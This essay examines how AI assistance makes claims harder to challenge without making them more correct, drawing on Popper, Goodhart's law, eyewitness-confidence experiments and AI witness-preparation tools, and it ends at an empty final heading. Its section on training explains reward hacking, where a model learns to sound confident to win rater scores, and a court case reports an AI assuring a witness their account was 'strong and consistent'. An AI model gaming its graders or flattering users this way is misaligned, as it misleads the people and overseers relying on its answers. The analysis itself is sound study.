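# When AI help makes claims harder to challenge without making them more correct

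## Correctness and defensibility: the distinction

Preparing a claim for criticism can make it more correct or merely harder to criticise. Suppose a scientist has tested a new method on two datasets and expects a reviewer to object that two is too few. The scientist can test the method on more datasets, or leave the experiments alone and describe the two datasets as complementary. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) tried this wording in a paper, and a language model reviewing that paper counted it among the strengths. Both approaches can improve a paper's chances, but only the extra tests help show whether the method works.

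Lawyers, scientists and debaters have long prepared for objections. Language models make this easier because they can list the likely objections to a draft within seconds and rewrite it to meet each one. Developers also train the models on scores from people or other models assigned to find fault. To discuss what such preparation achieves, it helps to distinguish a few terms.

Correctness is whether a claim is true, or whether an answer or a program does what someone asked for, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Defensibility is how likely a claim is to survive the challenges it will meet, whether or not it is correct. A critic is any person or model that looks for faults in a claim, such as a lawyer cross-examining a witness, a scientist reviewing a paper, someone paid to rate a chatbot's answers, or a model that grades another model. Pre-emption is answering an objection, reframing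 it or removing its target before a critic raises the objection.

Defensibility depends on who the critics are. A sloppy proof is quite defensible in front of a tired reviewer and hardly defensible in front of a specialist with time to check it, though it is equally correct in both cases. Pre-empting an objection can be honest or dishonest, because a writer can do it by deleting a false sentence or by rewording it until nobody notices the error.

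### What anticipating an objection does to a claim

Sometimes it leads to a correction, or to better support. The scientist runs the method on a third and a fourth dataset. If it fails there, the scientist withdraws the claim or narrows it to the kind of data where it holds; if it works, the claim now rests on more. (More evidence does not make a true claim any truer, of course. But authors who go looking for it will catch some of their false claims, and over many papers that raises the share that are correct.)

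Sometimes the claim becomes easier to check. The scientist publishes the code, explains the choice of datasets, and states in advance what result on new data would count against the method. These steps don't change whether the claim is true, but they give critics more to examine, so the claim should become more defensible if it is correct and less defensible if it is wrong.

Sometimes a claim becomes harder to fault although nothing behind it has changed. The writer adds a rationale for using the same two datasets, or replaces a definite statement with one vague enough to fit several outcomes. Critics then raise fewer objections, or raise them with less conviction, even though the method works no better than before.

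Criticism is meant to correct mistakes, so an author who corrects one before a critic responds saves everyone an exchange. Making a claim easier to check helps even when the author is wrong, because someone else can then find the mistake sooner and with less effort.

Making a claim harder to fault can also be useful, because critics raise plenty of bad objections. They misread, skim, and mistake nervousness for dishonesty or clumsy English for clumsy thinking. Karl Popper, in his autobiography *Unended Quest*, thought it "impossible to speak in such a way that you cannot be misunderstood", and advised rewording to avoid misunderstandings that have come up or that a writer can foresee. This kind of pre-emption is good practice. When it keeps a correct claim from being rejected over an unfair objection, readers gain a correct claim they would otherwise have lost, even though the claim is no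 more correct than it was.

A writer who can make a true result sound well motivated can usually do the same for a false one, and may not know whether the result they are writing about is true.

Narrowing a claim can make a paper more correct or only more defensible. If an author answers the objection about the two datasets by changing "in general" to "on these two datasets", the claim is more likely to be true because it covers less. This is a correction as long as the author sticks to the narrower claim. If the title and press release still describe a general method, the change only protects the author from the objection.

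### When surviving scrutiny is evidence

Most people cannot check most claims themselves, so they rely on whether a claim has survived scrutiny, such as peer review or questioning in court. This is reasonable only while wrong claims fail scrutiny more often than correct ones do. If critics passed both at the same rate, then however strict they seemed, their approval would not be evidence that a claim was correct.

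In an invented example, 60 of 100 claims are correct and 40 are wrong. Critics accept 90% of the correct claims and 30% of the wrong ones. The 30% is their false acceptance rate, which some studies call the false positive rate. The critics therefore accept 54 correct claims and 12 wrong ones, and 82% of these 66 accepted claims are correct.

Now every author gets AI help in anticipating objections, which changes how the claims are presented but not the support behind them. Critics pass 95% of the correct claims and 70% of the wrong ones, so 57 correct and 28 wrong claims survive, and 67% of the 85 survivors are correct. The same 60 claims are correct as before, but with the help critics pass three more of them, along with sixteen more wrong claims.

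The number to watch is the ratio of the two pass rates. Before the help it is 90 divided by 30, or 3.0: a correct claim is three times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Afterwards it is 95 divided by 70, or about 1.4. The ratio works as a multiplier on the odds:

odds that a survivor is correct = odds before scrutiny × (pass rate of correct claims ÷ pass rate of wrong claims)

Before scrutiny, the odds that a claim is correct are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying them by a ratio of 3.0 gives 4.5 to 1, which is the 82%. Multiplying by 1.36 (the unrounded 1.4) gives about 2 to 1, which is the 67%. At a ratio of exactly 1, 60% of the claims that pass would be correct, the same as before scrutiny. Below 1, passing would make a claim less likely to be correct.

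AI help doesn't have to work this way. With the same invented claims, it could help every correct claim that critics would have unfairly rejected to pass, while doing nothing for the wrong ones. Or it could leave the critics' pass rates unchanged and lead authors to correct 20 of the 40 wrong claims.

| Invented case | Correct claims | Survivors | Share of survivors that are correct | Ratio of pass rates |
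|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 66 | 82% | 3.0 |
| Help makes all claims harder to fault | 60 | 85 | 67% | 1.4 |
| Help rescues correct claims only | 60 | 72 | 83% | 3.3 |
| Help corrects half of the wrong claims | 80 | 78 | 92% | 3.0 |

The number of surviving claims rises in every case, and it rises most where the help does harm. Judging an AI writing assistant by how many more of its users' claims survive would therefore favor the worst one in the table. The ratio is not enough by itself either. It measures how well critics separate correct claims from wrong ones, which doesn't change when authors fix half of their mistakes, so it stays at 3.0 even though more of the claims are now correct.

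Rejections remain about as reliable when AI help makes every claim harder to fault. Without help, critics reject 34 claims, of which 28 (82%) are wrong. With help, they reject only 15, of which 12 (80%) are wrong. A critic's objection therefore deserves about as much attention as before. But the fact that a claim passed is no longer good evidence that it is correct, and passes are what most people see.

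All of this assumes that critics don't change, but real critics may. Reviewers who notice that nearly everything now sounds good can become stricter or stop giving credit for polish. We would have to measure whether they do so, and how fast, because we can't work it out by arithmetic.

### Immunising a theory against refutation

Long before language models existed, philosophers of science worried about the gap between surviving criticism and being right. Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, traced his worry to Vienna in 1919, where he did social work in the clinics of the psychologist Alfred Adler. He once described to Adler a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, though he had never seen the child. Popper came to think that Adler could have explained any case this way. The theory could account both for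 a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and for a man who gives his life trying to save the child. The first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue.

Popper decided that this reach, which admirers took for the theory's great strength, was a weakness. A theory that fits whatever happens forbids nothing, so its successes don't support it. He contrasted it with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift in 1919, their observations would have refuted the theory. Popper allowed that people can always rescue a theory after a failed test by adding an assumption or reinterpreting it, but he held that this destroys or at least lowers its scientific status. He distinguished that status from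 truth, since a theory that nobody can refute might be true and plenty of refutable ones are false. But an irrefutable theory can't gain support by passing tests, and the ratio of pass rates measures the same loss as it falls towards 1.

People can "immunize" any theory against criticism in this way, to use the "excellent term" that Popper credited to Hans Albert. Albert, like Popper, was a critical rationalist, a philosopher who holds that human reason can err in every field. In his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968), he argued that anyone can reach certainty by declaring some part of a belief off limits to objections. Certainty made this way is worthless as knowledge of the world.

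Popper thought it would be a mistake to forbid such protection, even though every theory can have it. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers could have called the theory refuted. Instead, they proposed an unseen outer planet. This looked like an excuse, but it was testable, and they then found Neptune. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), Popper made it a rule that scientists should accept an added assumption only if it makes the whole theory more testable, so that the theory rules out more than it did before.

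The rule is useful well outside physics, including in the case of the two datasets. If "they complement each other" means that the method should do well on sparse data for one reason and on dense data for another, a third dataset could refute it, and the reframing has made the claim easier to check. If no result on any dataset would count against the phrase, it is an immunisation. A reader can often tell which it is by asking the author what would show that the datasets are not complementary. However, the rule only sorts additions by how far they expose a claim to testing. A claim that is easy to test can still be wrong, so somebody still has to run the test.

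Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman, philosophers at Ghent, later catalogued ways of protecting a belief system from criticism. In the version included as a chapter in *Here be Dragons* (Boudry 2011), they define an immunising strategy as an argument that defenders bring to a belief system from outside and that makes it more or less invulnerable to evidence or reasoning. They call the protection an epistemic defence mechanism when it is part of the belief system's own structure. Conspiracy theories have such a mechanism, because a lack of evidence is what one would expect from a competent conspiracy.

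Two of the catalogued moves matter especially for written claims. The first is multiple endpoints, as in horoscopes, whose predictions are loose enough to match many different events. People remember the striking matches and forget the rest. The second is deflationary revision, which happens after the fact. Jehovah's Witnesses expected the return of Christ in 1873–74, and when nobody saw it they concluded that he had returned invisibly. Boudry also borrows the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's picture of a medieval castle, with pleasant open land (the bailey) that is hard to hold and a grim tower (the motte) that is easy to hold. A writer makes the strong claim until someone challenges it, retreats to the weak one, and returns to the strong one when the challenger has gone.

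Boudry adds two cautions. The first is that good science protects its theories too. In an account that goes back to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, scientists keep a belt of adjustable assumptions around their central ideas. There is often no clear point at which sensible adjustment turns into excuse-making. The second is that the people who make these moves need not be scheming, because a belief system can look designed to escape criticism even if nobody designed it. The same may be true of a text after many rounds of revision, if the author kept whatever drew fewer complaints.

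### Goodhart's law

Immunisation is something a defender does to one theory, whereas Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure when many people, or one very persistent process, optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) words it, a pattern that has held up in past data "will tend to collapse" when somebody starts using it to steer what happens. Keith Hoskin reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

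Claims that survive scrutiny are more likely to be correct, because careful people get more things right and also leave fewer openings for critics. Once authors work directly on making their claims survive scrutiny, survival becomes a less reliable sign of correctness.

*Embedded Agency* lists four ways in which this can happen, following a 2018 classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the regressional kind, the measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so the top scorers are partly just lucky, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal, often with little warning. The causal kind arises when someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal, and the adversarial kind when someone else has an interest in gaming the measure. An author who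 rewords a paper to prevent objections without changing the experiments is a fair example of the causal kind, and also of the adversarial kind if the author knows the result is weak.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result of optimizing a measure depends on how often the measure differs from the true goal by a very large amount, which is the tail of the discrepancy's distribution. Roughly, if very large discrepancies almost never occur, the highest scores still belong mostly to things that are good. If they are rare but not that rare, a search for the highest score will find those cases, because nothing else scores so high. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful.

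A claim's defensibility differs from its correctness to the extent that the claim survives challenges for reasons other than being correct. An author with one evening to revise can't widen this gap much, but a program that tries hundreds of rewordings and keeps the one the critic rates highest selects for wordings where the gap is large.

### How models learn from their critics

Training a language model can be a very large search of this sort. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. The raters are critics in the sense above, and they reward the answers they accept.

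To grade long or specialised answers, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grading model uses to score each answer. A rubric for medical advice might give five points for naming the likely cause and two for mentioning when to see a doctor. Rubrics make grading cheaper and more consistent, and they fix in advance which objections an answer will face.

The score that training raises, whatever its source, is a proxy reward that stands in for the quality developers want but cannot measure directly at that scale. Developers can check whether the score still reflects that quality by comparing it with a reference judgement, a more trusted assessment that is not used in training, such as a specialist's verdict on a sample of answers.

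Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the quality it stands for, or even while worsening it. It is an instance of Goodhart's law in training, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* notes that the best-known cases in AI come from reinforcement learning. It can happen without any intent to deceive. If raters accept confident wrong answers more often than hesitant wrong ones, training makes the model sound more confident, and the raters' scores rise even though a specialist checking the answers would find as many wrong ones as before.

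## Rehearsing an eyewitness for cross-examination

People can also come to sound more confident without being right more often. The clearest evidence from before AI is an eyewitness experiment by Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981), *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*. They staged a theft in front of 80 people who did not know it was staged, then showed them photo lineups, only some of which included the thief. Some witnesses picked the thief and others picked an innocent person, and the experimenters knew which witnesses were right.

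Half of the witnesses who were right, and half of those who were wrong, then met a "prosecutor". The prosecutor suggested that they rehearse answers to questions they might face in cross-examination, when the other side's lawyer tries to weaken a witness's testimony. According to *Mistaken identification* (Cutler and Penrod, 1995), the prosecutor also warned them that the defence lawyer would probably be antagonistic, look for inconsistencies and press them on details. The other witnesses got no briefing. Each cross-examination ended with a question about how confident the witness was in the identification. In groups of four, 152 people acting as jurors watched the cross-examinations of 38 witnesses.

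| Witnesses | Number | Average confidence (out of 7) | Jurors who believed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, not briefed | 10 | 5.25 | 40% |
| Correct, briefed | 10 | 5.33 | 45% |
| Mistaken, not briefed | 9 | 3.83 | 44% |
| Mistaken, briefed | 9 | 6.08 | 73% |

The briefing hardly changed the confidence of witnesses who had picked the thief, but it raised the confidence of mistaken witnesses by more than two points, leaving them surer of themselves than the correct ones. Among witnesses who were not briefed, confident ones were more likely to be right than hesitant ones. The briefing eliminated this link. Jurors were significantly more likely to vote guilty if the prosecutor had briefed the witness.

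If we treat a believed witness as a claim that has passed scrutiny, the jurors' false acceptance rate rose from 44% to 73% with briefing, while their pass rate for correct identifications rose only from 40% to 45%. The ratio of correct to false acceptance rates fell from 0.9 to 0.6. With this mix of witnesses, of the identifications jurors believed, about 50% were correct without a briefing and about 41% with one.

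The briefing could not have made any identification more accurate, because the witnesses had already chosen a photograph when they met the prosecutor. A scientist who expects an objection can run another experiment, but these witnesses had no way to see the thief again. If the briefing made people believe them more, it had to do so by changing how they testified.

On average, mistaken witnesses who went over the likely questions became more sure of their testimony. Rehearsal might instead have helped them notice how little they remembered of the thief's face and admit to being less sure. Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay thought the witnesses were sincere, writing that they "seem to convince themselves of their accuracy" (quoted in Cutler and Penrod).

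The jurors thought that more than a third of the witnesses had been coached, but their suspicions were unrelated to which witnesses had met the prosecutor. Distrusting the witnesses who seemed coached would therefore not have helped. The briefing was legal and easy to give, and a program that plays the opposing lawyer can now offer similar practice at any hour.

### How much the experiment can show

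Each condition had only nine mistaken witnesses. The numbers work out to four jurors per witness, so about 36 people judged the nine mistaken witnesses who had a briefing. But four judgments of the same witness are not independent observations of mistaken witnesses in general. Two or three unusually persuasive witnesses could have changed the 73% figure considerably.

The statistical evidence is also weaker for belief than for confidence. The rise in confidence was significant, but the effect of the briefing on belief narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), as did the tendency to believe mistaken witnesses more often than correct ones (p = 0.08).

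Jurors who watched unbriefed witnesses did no better than guessing: they believed 40% of the correct witnesses and 44% of the mistaken ones. This is odd, because the correct witnesses in that group were 1.4 points more confident than the mistaken ones, and jurors in this experiment generally believed witnesses who seemed confident. So the briefing removed a clue that these jurors had not managed to use. The experiment is better evidence that preparation spoils confidence as a sign of accuracy than that it makes jurors worse at judging witnesses.

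It's also unclear why only the mistaken witnesses gained. Cutler and Penrod suggest a ceiling effect, since the correct witnesses already averaged about 5.3 out of 7 and had little room to rise. But the mistaken witnesses reached 6.08, so the correct ones had some room. Perhaps people with a weak memory of the thief had more to gain from a well-rehearsed story, though we can't tell from this experiment.

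These mock jurors knew that nobody would go to prison, and they judged witnesses to a single staged theft. Lindsay, Wells and O'Connor (1989) tried to make the setting more realistic. In a courtroom in Kingston, Ontario, a practising lawyer playing the prosecutor spent 15 to 25 minutes with each witness, going over the case and the questions to come. A defence lawyer then cross-examined the witness. Mock jurors voted to convict in 68% of cases where the witness was right and 70% where the witness was wrong. Experienced lawyers did no better than advanced law students at helping jurors tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. But every witness was prepared, so we can't tell from this study how they would have done without preparation.

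### Telling witnesses they chose correctly

Other things besides rehearsal make witnesses more confident after the fact. Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, describe two experiments in which Shaw and McClure staged an interruption in a classroom and then questioned the students about it several times over days or weeks. The students grew more confident in the answers they had to repeat, but those answers became no more accurate. (Not every study of repeated questioning agrees; Cutler and Penrod cite one with opposing findings.)

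Researchers have since studied feedback far more than briefing. In 1998 Wells and Bradfield showed 352 people security footage of a gunman entering a shop, followed by a lineup that did not include him, so everyone who picked a face was wrong. The experimenter told some of them, "Good. You identified the actual suspect." These witnesses later remembered being more certain of their choice when they made it than the others did. They also remembered getting a better view of the gunman and paying more attention to his face, although they received the feedback after watching the footage. In a 2014 review that pooled experiments with more than 6,000 mock witnesses, 6% of mistaken witnesses who received no feedback were very confident, compared with 29% of those who did.

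A fellow witness can have the same effect. Luus and Wells (1994) gave mistaken witnesses different accounts of what another witness had done. Those told that the other witness had picked the same face rated their confidence at 8.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for those told nothing. Some were told within two minutes that the other witness had withdrawn the identification, but their average was still 8.5.

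*Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) explains this by noting that witnesses don't usually store a record of how sure they felt or how good their view was. When asked later, they infer it from what they know by then. If they seem to have picked the right person, they conclude that they must have had a good view. In an earlier experiment by Wells and Bradfield, witnesses spent three minutes thinking privately about their confidence, view and attention before they got any feedback. This largely erased the effect, presumably because they now had earlier opinions to remember.

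Wells and colleagues expected that a delay would help in the same way, by giving witnesses time to form their own opinions. They tested 253 mistaken witnesses and gave some of them the feedback 48 hours after the lineup. The delayed feedback distorted their memories as much as immediate feedback did, so a delay alone was not a substitute for asking witnesses to consider how sure they were.

This may explain part of the 1981 result. A prosecutor who prepares a witness for trial implies that the witness picked the police's suspect. Smalarz and Wells found in 2020 that merely asking mistaken witnesses to testify can make them more confident. But the unbriefed witnesses in 1981 also had to face cross-examination, so being called to testify can't explain the whole difference between the groups.

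### Whether cross-examination repairs the damage

The legal system relies on defence lawyers to challenge confident witnesses and expose unreliable testimony. Early experiments gave mixed results on how well this works. In 1979, Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson found that jurors believed 76% of correct witnesses and 86% of mistaken ones after neutral questions. After leading questions, which push a witness towards a particular answer, jurors believed 84% of correct witnesses and 73% of mistaken ones.

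In another experiment, by Wells and Leippe (1981), a tougher style of questioning reduced jurors' belief in correct witnesses more than in mistaken ones. The lawyer corrected witnesses whenever they got a minor detail of the crime wrong. Jurors then believed only 38% of the correct witnesses, down from 75%, and 58% of the mistaken ones, down from 71%. But witnesses who remembered more of the minor details were slightly less likely to have identified the thief correctly.

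Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested whether cross-examination could undo the effects of feedback. They showed 128 witnesses a video of a man switching bags at an airport, and arranged the lineups so that half of the witnesses identified him and half identified someone else. Some then heard, "Good job! You got the guy." An interviewer took each witness's testimony on video, then cross-examined them, asking whether anyone had told them they were right. If so, the interviewer pressed them on whether this had affected their answers. Another 128 people each watched four of the witnesses and judged whether each had identified the right man. Half of these viewers saw the cross-examination, and the rest saw only the testimony.

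Under cross-examination, every witness who had received feedback admitted it, and by the end 92% accepted that it might have influenced them. But their admissions did not reliably show whether it had. Witnesses who denied that feedback had affected their certainty were as certain as those who conceded that it had, and both groups were more certain than witnesses who had received no feedback.

Watching the cross-examination made no significant difference to whom the viewers believed. When witnesses had received no feedback, viewers believed 70% of the correct ones and 33% of the mistaken ones, a ratio of 2.2. With feedback, they believed 68% and 57%, a ratio of 1.2. So these viewers could tell correct witnesses from mistaken ones quite well without feedback, whereas the 1981 jurors could not, even when the witnesses had not been briefed. The 2022 study is therefore better evidence than the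 1981 study that contaminated confidence makes critics worse at spotting mistakes.

The viewers may not have known how much a few encouraging words can change a memory. Lebensfeld and Smalarz also suggest that the cross-examination may have given the viewers a reason to believe the witness, because they learned from it that someone who seemed to know the answer had said the identification was right. But the interviewer was following a script, and a skilled defence lawyer with an expert witness on memory might do better.

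### Asking at the right time

For decades, many psychologists took experiments like these to mean that an eyewitness's confidence is close to worthless. Courts followed them, and in 2012 New Jersey adopted instructions telling jurors that confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy. Wells himself later argued that such advice goes too far. Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed the research in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* and concluded that confidence is highly informative when police run a fair lineup and record the witness's confidence immediately.

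A fair lineup has one suspect among people known to be innocent who look similar enough that the suspect doesn't stand out. The person running it should not influence the witness's choice, which is easiest if they don't know who the suspect is. Under these conditions, adults who identify a suspect with high confidence at this first test are usually right. Low confidence at the first test is a warning sign under any conditions. Researchers now generally agree that a witness's confidence is informative at the first test but not in court, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Black-and-white?*.

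Jennifer Thompson's identification of Ronald Cotton shows how much a witness's confidence can grow between the first identification and the trial. When police showed her photographs after she was raped, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police then told her things that confirmed her choice. At the trial in 1985 she identified Cotton confidently, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells report that this pattern was common in cases where DNA evidence later exonerated someone a witness had misidentified. In the cases that Brandon Garrett examined, most of the witnesses had low confidence at first, but all of them were highly confident by the trial.

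The 1981 experiment is therefore a better argument for recording a witness's confidence before anyone helps the witness prepare than for telling jurors to ignore confidence. The unbriefed witnesses who were right were clearly more confident than those who were wrong, so their confidence did carry information until the prosecutor prepared them. (They stated it at the end of a cross-examination rather than straight after the lineup, so the match with the newer research is not exact.) Preparation can't alter a record made beforehand, and the defence can use that record to challenge a witness who has since become certain.

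Police have to record what a witness says early on, and jurors have to give that record weight. A 2013 survey cited in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) found that only 31% of US police agencies used lineups run by someone who didn't know which person was the suspect. Smalarz also tested whether showing people a video of what a witness said before the witness got feedback would protect or correct their judgements, and it did not appear to do either. But feedback in that experiment had not made people worse at telling correct witnesses from mistaken ones, so the experiment was a poor test of whether an early recording can repair that damage.

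## AI simulations in preparing a legal case

Lawyers and witnesses can now rehearse with software that plays a witness, a judge or an opposing lawyer. These programs use much the same language models, but their effect on the testing of claims depends on who is practising. A lawyer who learns to ask better questions should catch more false claims, whereas a witness who has rehearsed the answers is harder to catch out, whether or not the testimony is correct.

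### Practice for the questioner

Before an American lawsuit reaches trial, lawyers usually question the other side's witnesses under oath in a deposition. Junior lawyers get little practice at this, because hiring actors is expensive and clients don't want a beginner learning on a real witness. In 2026 the legal training company AltaClaro launched DepoSim, a simulator it developed with the transcription firm Verbit. According to LawNext, the user uploads an outline of questions and picks a personality for the witness, such as an overtalker or a polished professional, and another for the opposing lawyer. The user asks questions aloud, and the program answers as the witness and objects as the opposing lawyer. In one demonstration, it objected to a question that asked two things at once.

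Within minutes of the session's end, DepoSim scored the user against a rubric and cited the place in the transcript where the compound question came up. The rubric covers skills such as handling exhibits, managing time and following up on the witness's answers. None of the categories LawNext lists measures whether the lawyer uncovered a mistake or a lie. Testers, including lawyers at six large firms, used the program for more than 160 hours, and 97% strongly agreed that it was valuable for training, but their approval isn't evidence that they now learn more from real witnesses.

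The law firm Freshfields describes a similar tool for arbitration in *The virtual witness stand* (2025). Lawyers upload witness statements, expert reports and transcripts, and a "witness bot" answers their spoken questions in the role of a particular witness. They can also tell the bot to give some wrong answers, to see how the questioner responds. This is useful because the team knows which answers are wrong and can count how many the questioner catches, which it couldn't do with a real witness.

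Teachers and researchers have built simulated witnesses too. In *AI Praxis*, Cheong, Ang and Ng (2025) describe law students at the National University of Singapore questioning chatbot witnesses in class and then discussing each other's approach. In *Design and Evaluation of a Courtroom Examination AI Simulation System*, Liao used Taiwanese criminal case files to simulate witnesses under pressure and had the results rated for accuracy, adaptability, human-likeness and consistency. Those ratings measure how convincing the witness is, but not whether practising on it makes anyone better at spotting false testimony.

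Other tools help during the real deposition. Law360's *'Mouthpiece' Or Assistant?* reports that Verbit's Legal Visor and a rival, Deposely, transcribe testimony live, flag inconsistencies and suggest follow-up questions. The article's title comes from the ethics lawyer Jayne Reardon, who worries that a lawyer who reads out such questions is no longer using independent judgement. Murray (2026), in *Real-Time AI Advocacy*, imagines a lawyer asking a model to compare an opposing expert's stated method with the data in the expert's report. The lawyer confirms that the two don't match, then has the model chart the difference for the jury.

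If an expert's data contradict the stated method, the jury should hear about it. But a program that flags every inconsistency will also flag trivial ones, so it helps only if the lawyer challenges the expert on the ones that matter. In an earlier experiment, when a lawyer corrected eyewitnesses on minor details, jurors lost more faith in the accurate witnesses than in the mistaken ones.

### Practice for the person who has to answer

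In *Six Secrets to Using Gen AI as Your Mock Courtroom* (2025), the patent trial lawyer James Yoon explains how lawyers can use a chatbot to rehearse for judges' questions. The lawyer summarises the facts, the legal standard and both sides' briefs as neutrally as possible, then asks the chatbot to play a sceptical judge. It can also play the opposing lawyer in several styles, such as "aggressive" or "professorial". Yoon uses the results to strengthen weak points, prepare rebuttals and frame the issues in the client's favour.

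Testing a case in an AI simulation may improve the argument, since a lawyer who finds a weakness can look for a better precedent or drop the point. Bloomberg Government's *How Litigators Can Use AI to Boost Preparation for Jury Trials* suggests that early testing may even change a side's strategy enough to avoid a trial. Some of the resulting changes only improve the wording, but the judge knows the lawyer is arguing for a client, and both the judge and the opponent can look up the cases.

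Nobody can check a witness's memory directly, and several products now train witnesses. ZenWitness (2025) advertises a program that questions people by voice, as a lawyer would in a deposition, and reports on their confidence, tone, pacing and clarity. The lawyer reads the report and has the client repeat the exercise until the client seems ready. The maker of another program, listed on Product Hunt, offers an "AI barrister" that reacts to each answer and scores both its substance and the witness's voice. The maker describes the idea behind it this way: "witnesses are actors while lawyers are directors and the jury the audience." Nordstrom's *Exploring a new method of witness preparation using AI* describes a method in which AI looks for hesitation in a witness's answers and suggests ways to clarify or enhance them.

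A program that scores witnesses on hesitation can't distinguish nervousness from a failure to remember, and it rewards both kinds of witness for sounding surer. In the 1981 briefing experiment, the witnesses who gained confidence from rehearsal were the mistaken ones. A program could compare an answer with the case papers and point out a contradiction, which might lead the witness to correct the answer. If the papers don't cover the point, the program can only assess how good the answer sounds.

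| Tool | What it does | Whom it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| DepoSim | Plays a witness and scores the lawyer's technique | Challenger |
| Witness bots | Answer questions in the role of a real witness, using the case papers | Challenger |
| Legal Visor, Deposely | Flag inconsistencies and suggest questions during a deposition | Challenger |
| Chatbot as judge or opponent | Raises likely objections to a lawyer's argument | Person challenged |
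| ZenWitness | Questions a witness and scores confidence, tone, pacing and clarity | Person challenged |
| AI barrister | Questions a witness and scores answers and voice | Person challenged |

The last column describes the usual use. A legal team could also build a witness bot from its own witness's statement, use it to find the weakest answers, and prepare the real witness to give better ones.

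### What lawyers may do with a witness

American lawyers may prepare witnesses extensively. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 508, *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* (2023), treats preparation as part of a lawyer's duty to a client. Lawyers may review likely lines of cross-examination with the witness, show the witness documents, and suggest words that make the witness's meaning clear. They may not advise or help a witness to testify falsely. For example, a lawyer may explain that "I do not recall" is an acceptable answer when it is true, but may not add that the less the witness recalls, the better. State rules take precedence over the opinion, but lawyers still consult it. An ethics column from the law firm Stinson, for instance, recommended it in May 2026.

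The opinion leaves open how far a lawyer may script true testimony. It cites a federal court in California that called it unacceptable to direct a witness to use particular words. It also cites an article about a federal case in Illinois in which the court did not regard question-and-answer scripts as prohibited coaching.

English law is much stricter. In *R v Momodou* (2005), guards from an immigration detention centre had attended training arranged by their employer's solicitors before they testified about a disturbance there. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions but ruled that nobody may train or coach a witness for a criminal trial. The court reasoned that an honest witness may unknowingly shift the emphasis of an account to fit what seems more accurate or better remembered, until "the evidence may no longer be their own."

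Witnesses may still learn how a trial works, which English lawyers call familiarisation. This can include a mock cross-examination, as long as it does not touch on their own evidence, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI*. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025) adds that the trainers must know nothing about the case. The ban on coaching also applies in civil cases, according to Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach*.

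Mr Justice Pitchford gave a good argument for familiarisation in *Regina v Salisbury* (2004). He thought that witnesses who had learned about the process would give a more coherent account, without any unfair advantage over others. That could well help a truthful witness who is frightened of the courtroom. He also doubted that a jury's final view of a witness would depend on an easy or confident manner, but the eyewitness experiments suggest that it often does.

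The American rule bars lawyers from helping a witness say something false. It would not have stopped the briefing in the 1981 experiment, because the prosecutor did not ask anyone to lie. The English rule requires the testimony to remain the witness's own, so it also covers sincere mistakes. Its drawback is that some accurate witnesses will testify badly when a rehearsal could have helped them.

### A witness who rehearsed with a chatbot

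The English courts have already had to apply their rule to AI. The Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) concerned a rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. A download of the complainant's phone turned up two documents. They contained a summary of the complainant's account and 24 likely questions from a defence lawyer, each with a suggested answer. The complainant said they had put material into an AI to prepare for court. (The defence suspected a human author, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that the AI had written the documents.)

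The AI had introduced its summary by promising to show "how strong and consistent your account actually is," though it could not know whether the account was true. Such encouragement resembles the feedback that made mistaken eyewitnesses more confident.

The defence argued that no cross-examination could separate the complainant's own evidence from someone else's. The trial judge decided a fair trial had become impossible and halted the case. The Court of Appeal agreed that coaching by any means is forbidden, and said courts should firmly discourage witnesses from preparing with AI. But it reversed the decision and ordered a retrial. The complainant had given their main account in a recorded police interview, apparently years before using the AI, so only their answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The jury could also read everything the AI had suggested, whereas human coaching usually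 leaves no record.

The early interview is a strong safeguard, like an early record of an eyewitness's confidence, but the record of the AI's suggestions is a weaker one. The judges had the AI's text but acknowledged that they did not know what the complainant had typed to get it. They had the text only because the trial judge ordered a download of the whole phone, and the Court of Appeal was uneasy about how intrusive that order was. A witness who practises aloud may leave even less of a record. The maker of the AI barrister says that practice videos are erased at logout unless the user downloads them.

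In the same trial, the complainant also prepared in a way that could make testimony more correct. When the defence challenged them about where they had been at a certain time, they went home, searched their cloud storage and returned with screenshots showing their movements that night. Both sides could check those records, which might have contradicted the complainant, whereas the suggested answers gave the court nothing new to check.

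### Declaring AI use in witness statements

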